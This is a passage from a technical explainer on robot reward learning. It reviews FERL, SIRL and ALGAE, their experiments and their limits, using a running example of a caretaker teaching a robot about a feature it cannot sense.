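In the experiments, the robot's state consisted of 36 numbers, of which 27 were the coordinates of two objects and the arm's seven joints, and nine described the orientation of the robot's hand. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the extended version of the FERL paper, assumes that the objects' positions are known and suggests that a vision system could supply them.

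The laptop's position was therefore already in the input. The "missing" feature was max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between hand and laptop. The other five features in the study were also functions of the recorded positions or orientations. They were missing from the reward learner's list in the same way as the archive strip, and the robot got access to them by using its full state. FERL adds a person's examples of what to compute from that state, but no new sensor.

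The earlier argument about identical inputs therefore applies to φ as well. Suppose the caretaker gives traces that lead away from the wall on an evening when somebody is asleep. The network learns "nearness to this wall", and the robot avoids the wall every evening. If the caretaker pushes it back towards the path on an evening when nobody is asleep, the push changes a feature that the robot now has. The push therefore looks well explained, and the robot lowers that feature's weight without checking for a missing feature. The weight will go up and down with the sleeper's visits for as long as the caretaker keeps correcting the robot.

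Even when the state contains the feature, the other inputs can make it harder to learn. Training on all 36 numbers went badly for some features because many of the numbers are correlated, so the researchers used either positions or orientations for each feature. They also tried choosing the set automatically, by training a network on each set with half the traces and keeping the one that did better on the other half. This method picked the right set about 85% of the time, and the learned feature was worse when it picked the wrong one. For a feature that penalised passing over or between two objects, the network learned only the rough shape from the 27 coordinates, but it learned the finer structure when the researchers cut the input to the nine that mattered.

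The traces also have to include different positions of the object the feature depends on. If the laptop never moves during the lesson, "distance from the laptop" and "distance from this spot on the table" always decrease together. To teach a laptop feature that would work in new locations, the researchers recorded 40 traces instead of the usual 20, with the laptop in several places. A caretaker who wants the robot to respect archive doors in other buildings would likewise have to give it the doors' positions and teach it at more than one door.

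### Comparison with a deep reward learner

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a maximum entropy method that uses a neural network to learn the reward directly from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third, which was distance from the laptop, the table, or a person. One of the known features was irrelevant, and the true reward weighted the other known feature and the missing feature equally. The neural network received the same two known features and the 27 coordinates, so both methods' inputs contained enough information to compute the missing feature.

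FERL learned from up to ten traces and a push, while the deep learner used up to ten full demonstrations. In the extended paper, traces averaged 31 states and demonstrations averaged 61, so the deep learner had more data. Even so, FERL's reward was closer to the true one across 10,000 test positions of the arm, whatever the number of traces or demonstrations (p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily as traces were added, while the deep learner's error showed no such trend as demonstrations were added. The researchers also planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal, and FERL's paths scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001).

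*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* then removed all the initial features. People taught FERL each feature with up to ten traces, and the robot learned how to combine the features from one to three demonstrations. The deep learner had up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations for rewards with one, two or three features, respectively. FERL and the deep learner planned about equally good paths when the reward depended only on distance from the table, but FERL's paths were better when the reward had two or three features (p = 0.0097).

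These are strong results for so little data, but the test suits FERL in that the true reward was always a weighted sum of exactly the taught features, which is the form FERL assumes. The deep learner had to learn that structure from data. A reward that depended on an untaught feature would be a harder test.

### Twelve people in a simulator

An expert who knew the algorithm provided the traces in those experiments. For a user study, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30, all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. After a practice session, each gave ten traces for each of three features.

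The features the participants taught were much better than randomly initialised ones (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than those from expert traces in the same simulator (p = 0.0964). With only 12 participants, the second result doesn't show that they taught as well as the experts. When the robot lacked a single feature, a reward built on the participants' version of it was more accurate than the deep learner's (p < 0.0001), even though the deep learner had expert demonstrations on the physical robot.

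FERL no longer did significantly better than the deep learner when the robot had to build its whole reward from features that participants had taught, because errors in several features added up. The researchers suggest that physical traces would have helped, since distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen, but they did not test this.

The study also leaves out the hardest step, working out which feature is missing. The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether people can teach features they know only implicitly, as someone who instinctively pushes a robot away might have to.

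Some features may be impossible to teach by this method. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may care about without knowing which movements would demonstrate it. A strict limit, such as a line the robot must not cross, is also hard to teach because its value doesn't fall gradually along the trace. FERL also has no way to reject a badly taught feature. The researchers suggest repeating the reliability estimate after adding the new feature, or showing the person what the robot has learned.

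### Order without size

The evidence for FERL is experimental. A theorem about recovering the feature would need further assumptions, because a trace gives the order of its states but not how much the feature changes between them. For example, if the states in a trace have nearness values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, squaring those values gives 9, 4, 1 and 0, which puts the states in the same order. If we rescale both lists to run from 1 to 0, the second state has a value of 0.67 in the first list and 0.44 in the second.

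Both versions fit the trace, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose a detour has a penalty of 0.5 and standing at the closest point has a penalty of 1. The robot should take the detour to avoid the second state if the penalty is proportional to nearness, but not if it is proportional to the square of nearness. Unlimited traces between the same high and low values would not show which version is correct, and the later push adjusts only one overall weight. The optional percentages can help because a person can start a trace at the second state and say how strong the feature is there.

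In practice, the network tends to learn some shapes over others, and this tendency determines what the data leave open. In most of Bobu and colleagues' tests, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. However, the distance features in those tests changed at a constant rate up to a cutoff, so the results provide little evidence about features that change more unevenly.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

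*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is meant for people who cannot break down what they care about into separate, teachable features. The method shows a person three robot movements and asks which two are most similar. The assumption is that people will judge two movements similar if they match in everything that matters, even if they look different in other ways.

A neural network turns each movement ξ into a short list of numbers φ(ξ). Let d be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person says that movements A and B are alike and C is the odd one out, training minimises

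max( d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0 ) + max( d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0 ),

which pulls A and B together and pushes C away from both until it is farther off by a margin m. The robot then learns a reward on top of these lists from ordinary comparisons, in which the person says which of two movements is better. The similarity answers add information about what to distinguish, but the network still computes φ from the recorded movement.

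In simulation, the true reward depended on four features, and the simulated person picked the two movements that were closest in those features. Each robot-arm movement was a list of 2,037 numbers. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's representations predicted the four features better than those of any rival method, and rewards built on them ranked new movements more accurately. With 100 answers, the version that learned from similarity alone did no better than a randomly initialised network. Random networks also often beat networks pre-trained on people's preferences, so a representation that has learned the wrong features can be worse than an untrained one.

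Ten people then gave 100 similarity answers each. Their combined answers produced a representation about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features in the study (p < 0.0001). Rewards built on it also predicted participants' preferences better (p = 0.0246). Predicting each person's preferences with only the other nine people's similarity answers gave almost the same result. But the benefit was much smaller than in simulation, and some participants found it hard to weigh one feature against the other. The researchers had also described both features beforehand, so the study isn't evidence that similarity judgements can reveal a feature nobody has named.

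#### A misleading answer

A similarity answer can do harm if it depends on something the recorded movement leaves out. Suppose the caretaker compares three trips: A takes the path on a quiet evening, B takes the detour, and C takes the path while someone is asleep. The caretaker calls A and B alike because neither woke anyone. But A and C have the same recorded movement, so d(A, C) = 0 and d(B, C) = d(A, B), and the training objective becomes d(A, B) + 2m.

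It is smallest when d(A, B) is zero, so this answer teaches the network to treat the path and the detour as the same, even though the robot needs to distinguish them. Other answers may teach the network to distinguish the two routes again, but none can teach it to distinguish A from C.

Bobu and colleagues recognise that the context isn't always part of the robot's state. For example, a person may want the robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table but not mind how it carries other mugs. SIRL shares one representation between contexts and learns a separate reward for each. This could give the robot one reward for quiet evenings and another for evenings with a sleeper, much like the rewards for hidden groups of demonstrators, but somebody would still have to tell the robot which reward applies on a given evening.

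### Features proposed by a language model

A language model can sometimes suggest a feature without any person naming or demonstrating it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built a method called ALGAE around this idea:

1. Learn weights for the present features from the demonstrations, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
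2. Plan the best path under the resulting reward.
3. Give a language model the demonstration, the robot's path and a description of the scene, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
4. Ask the language model for code that computes this feature, and add it to the list.
5. Refit the weights and compare the new path with the demonstration. Repeat the procedure if they still differ too much.

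The language model adds general knowledge of what people tend to care about, which can help where demonstrations can't. For example, if asked whether the caretaker avoids the archive door or its red doormat, a language model would probably pick the door, and such guesses would often be right.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE with GPT-4o on small grids and a simulated robot arm. After training, they moved the relevant object to see whether the robot had learned the right feature. The table gives the true reward of the robot's path, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst.

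| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model proposes features from the description alone | Language model also sets the weights | Reward learned from the full state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Water (grid) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
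| Height above table (arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Keeping the cup upright (arm) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from a person (arm) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The contrast between the two paths clearly helps, because without it the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features. ALGAE only tied on the feature in the last row, although Peng and colleagues write that it did better than the alternatives on every feature. When they changed the robot's goal instead of moving the object, the method in which the language model also set the weights scored 0.67 on that feature, and ALGAE scored 0.66.

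ALGAE also improved over several rounds when two features were missing. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, it used three demonstrations per task to learn behaviors such as keeping a dripping rag away from a textbook. Its lead over the language model alone was larger in cluttered rooms, where the language model proposed features for objects irrelevant to the task.

#### Where the extra input comes from

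ALGAE comes closer than FERL to extending the input. In the grid tests, the listed state contains only the robot's coordinates at nine steps (18 numbers), but the language model also received a file with the type, colour and position of every object. The code for "distance to lava" needs the lava's position, which the 18 numbers don't include. If the full-state learner had only those numbers, as the description suggests, it couldn't have accounted for lava that had moved, so the grid comparison is unfair to it. The arm tests are fairer because the state there includes the objects' positions, and the full-state learner still did about as badly as a random path on most of them.

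The real robot already had cameras, and image-recognition software used their images to produce the list of objects. Without them, the reward could not have depended on a textbook, because the ten numbers describing the robot's body did not include it.

The instructions to the language model enforce this limit. For the real robot, they require a feature "computable from the state features in the scene (and no other information)". If asked why the caretaker avoids a wall at night, a language model might well guess that somebody is asleep behind it. The instructions rule out that answer, and even without them the code would have no variable to read. The guess could still help a designer decide which sensor to install, but ALGAE would instead produce a proxy it can compute, such as distance from the wall.

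#### When the guess is wrong

Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only when the language model's prior matches what the person wants. If an owner wants a strip of floor kept clear for private reasons, that preference may be hard to infer. A more capable language model would probably do better, but an unusual preference can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one if both explain the same few demonstrations.

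Step 5 should catch some wrong guesses, because a bad feature leaves the robot's path different from the demonstration. But in the simulated experiments, Peng and colleagues measured this difference using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. They suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead, but leave that test to future work. They also offer no theorem. Their stated aim is to find the most probable combination of features and weights, but sampling one suggestion at a time from a language model isn't guaranteed to find it.

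### Features in preference data for language models

The same approach could work on the comparisons that developers use to train language models. An analyst could give a language model pairs of responses and people's choices between them, then ask what the preferred responses have in common. The answer might include "is shorter" or "admits uncertainty", and a program could score every response for these properties and fit a weight to each property. Readable features would help the analyst spot a proxy such as length.

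A conventional reward model already receives the full text, so these features add no information to its input. Suppose some readers preferred short answers because they were on their phones, and the data don't record the device. The analysis would find a preference for brevity and apply it to people at their desks too. Even if a language model produced the right explanation, a pair of responses wouldn't show which device the reader had. Developers would have to record the device or ask readers for their reasons.

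### Measuring the feature

The caretaker could easily name the sleeper as the missing feature, but a trace, a similarity judgement or a piece of code can't help because the robot has no input from which to compute whether someone is sleeping tonight. A microphone, a booking calendar or a button that the caretaker presses on the way past could supply that information. If the signal were perfect and the reward class could use it, Haug and colleagues' teaching risk would fall to zero for a caretaker who cares only about the sleeper.

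A real microphone would make mistakes. If it missed one sleeper in ten and gave a false alarm on one quiet evening in twenty, it would be exactly as accurate as the corridor light in the earlier example, and the robot would learn the same values for the path from either. But the microphone would stay as accurate in a building where the light is always on, provided the walls there are no thicker.
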